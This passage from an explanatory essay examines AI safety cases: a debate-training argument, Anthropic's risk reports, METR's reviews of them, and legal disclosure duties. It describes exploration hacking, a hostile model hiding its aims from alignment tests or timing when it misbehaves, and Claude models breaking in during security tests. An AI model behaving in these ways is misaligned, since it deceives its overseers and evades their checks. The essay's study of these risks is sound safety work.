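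The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in this game.
2. A model that plays that well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share below a fixed limit.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim fails if the model avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them, a behavior that researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, a dishonest model might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that this is not happening and say that they do not yet know how to get it.

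The second claim fails if a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. The researchers think a new set of rules avoids this, provided that small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the answer much. The claim also needs human judges who reward correct answers reliably enough. In experiments with people and language models, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judges lack, but so far not when the debaters have little or no such advantage.

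For the fourth claim, the agent must work where a few bad decisions do little damage. If ρ is the most harm that one decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the next round of training, then ρ × k must be small compared with everything at stake. If the worst email an assistant could write would cost $100 and retraining followed every 50 emails, the most it could lose between rounds would be $5,000. If one email could give away a trade secret worth millions, the argument would not apply.

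Buhl and colleagues do not think the sketch can support a strong argument for alignment yet. Even a completed version would only limit how often the model goes wrong. That would not be enough to meet Christiano's definition, because a model with hostile aims could stay within the limit and choose when to misbehave. The sketch does offer a kind of evidence that behavioural tests do not provide. If training really rewards honesty, and the model has learned to get nearly all the reward, it matters much less whether the model can recognise a test.

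### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published arguments of this kind about its own models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company expected to face. Anthropic released it with an internal review and an external review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic builds its argument about misalignment from eight claims and lists four limitations. The third claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects it everywhere and that the company does not know about. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says each argument alone makes such misalignment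 only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

These arguments partly depend on each other. A model that could hide its aims would undermine the alignment tests, and if earlier models could do the same, the company's good experience with them would be weaker evidence too. The four arguments together are therefore weaker than four independent ones would be, and nobody knows by how much.

Over the same period, evidence emerged against the company's earlier conclusions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The list of counter-evidence in a safety case is meant to include admissions like these.

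Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

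In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted an argument from inability but was unconvinced by the argument that the models behave as intended. Its agreement is therefore little evidence about more capable models, and almost none about the aims of an agent that someone else builds on July's models.

### What outside reviewers can find

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team has six people, with company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, as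 Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require some redactions.

Outside review has already caught ordinary mistakes. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much even without that error. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reader who sees only that a reviewer agreed with a conclusion won't know whether the original argument supported it.

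Preparing to show files to an outsider can help even before the outsider reads them. Of the four break-ins by Claude models during security tests, Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that, while assembling material for METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts its search had missed, which contained the fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

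With deeper access, METR could also question a conclusion in more detail. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers often cannot check such judgements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than redacting evidence without saying so, but readers have to trust METR where they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic. Even with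 access to the hidden evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

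These objections are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to doubt its findings. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but a timid reviewer would do the same, so the agreement is modest evidence. A timid reviewer would be much less likely to publish that a report is far from adequate. METR's criticisms therefore deserve more weight than its endorsements, even though Anthropic is free to ignore them.

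Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Small builders can provide repeatable tests more easily than they can host embedded auditors. The email assistant's builder could give the code, the 60 attacks and the trial data to one competent outsider, who would find the 40% within an hour.

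### Arguments that only confirm

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed serious dangers. Feakins and colleagues call the result of such an exercise "paper safety".

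Critics in AI safety have the same worry. Feakins and colleagues discuss two objections. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, while Bowen and colleagues fear that developers will produce one convincing case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe bad practice. Safety engineers collect evidence about hazards from the first design until they retire the system, and keep testing after release. This defends the method but not necessarily the way AI companies use it, which Feakins and colleagues also criticize.

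Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the engineering it involves. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one step in showing this. AI safety cases mostly argue that developers looked for problems in a finished model and found none. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two. The email example shows why that argument matters. Testers tried 60 attacks and 3 worked, which seems to support a security claim until somebody works out what it implies for 40 more attacks.

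It is less clear how much AI developers can take from aviation. Engineers can calculate whether a wing will hold, but nobody can yet calculate what aims a training process will produce, so AI developers have to depend more on testing the trained model. The scaffold is different because much of it is ordinary software. For example, restricting which records an email assistant can open is an early design decision of the kind that Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to document.

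Clymer and colleagues suggest countering one-sided safety cases by reviewing a "risk case" alongside them, as if the system were on trial. Feakins and colleagues answer that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither fact shows that using both would fail for AI. A builder can try it cheaply by paying somebody outside the team to write the most convincing argument that the top claim is false, then publishing that argument with the builder's reply.

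### What developers disclose and what the law asks

The largest developers now publish a lot. Besides Anthropic's reports, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR says that none of the four companies removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. In its October announcement, Anthropic also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

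Such documents mostly concern models and the developers' own use of them. Someone who buys an email assistant from a small company learns little from them, because they do not cover the assistant's prompts, its filter or the records it can open.

Legal duties are also heaviest for the largest developers. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a safety case. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to explain in detail why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

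For scaffolded products, the duties depend on the use. The EU's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Its provider must document and test it, state its accuracy in the instructions for use, and protect it against outsiders who try to manipulate its results. These duties usually would not apply to an ordinary email assistant. They were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. A company can also be certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI and does not show that a particular product resists attack.

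In the United States, advertising rules apply to small builders too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an objective claim about a product as deceptive if the seller had no reasonable basis for it. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53% accurate on general text in independent tests. A builder who advertises that a filter "blocks 99% of prompt injections" could also be asked for evidence. A builder who says only that a product is "aligned" is probably safer from the FTC, because so vague a claim is hard to prove false. The law may therefore give builders a reason to make vague claims instead of giving numbers, and customers who want numbers will have to ask for them.
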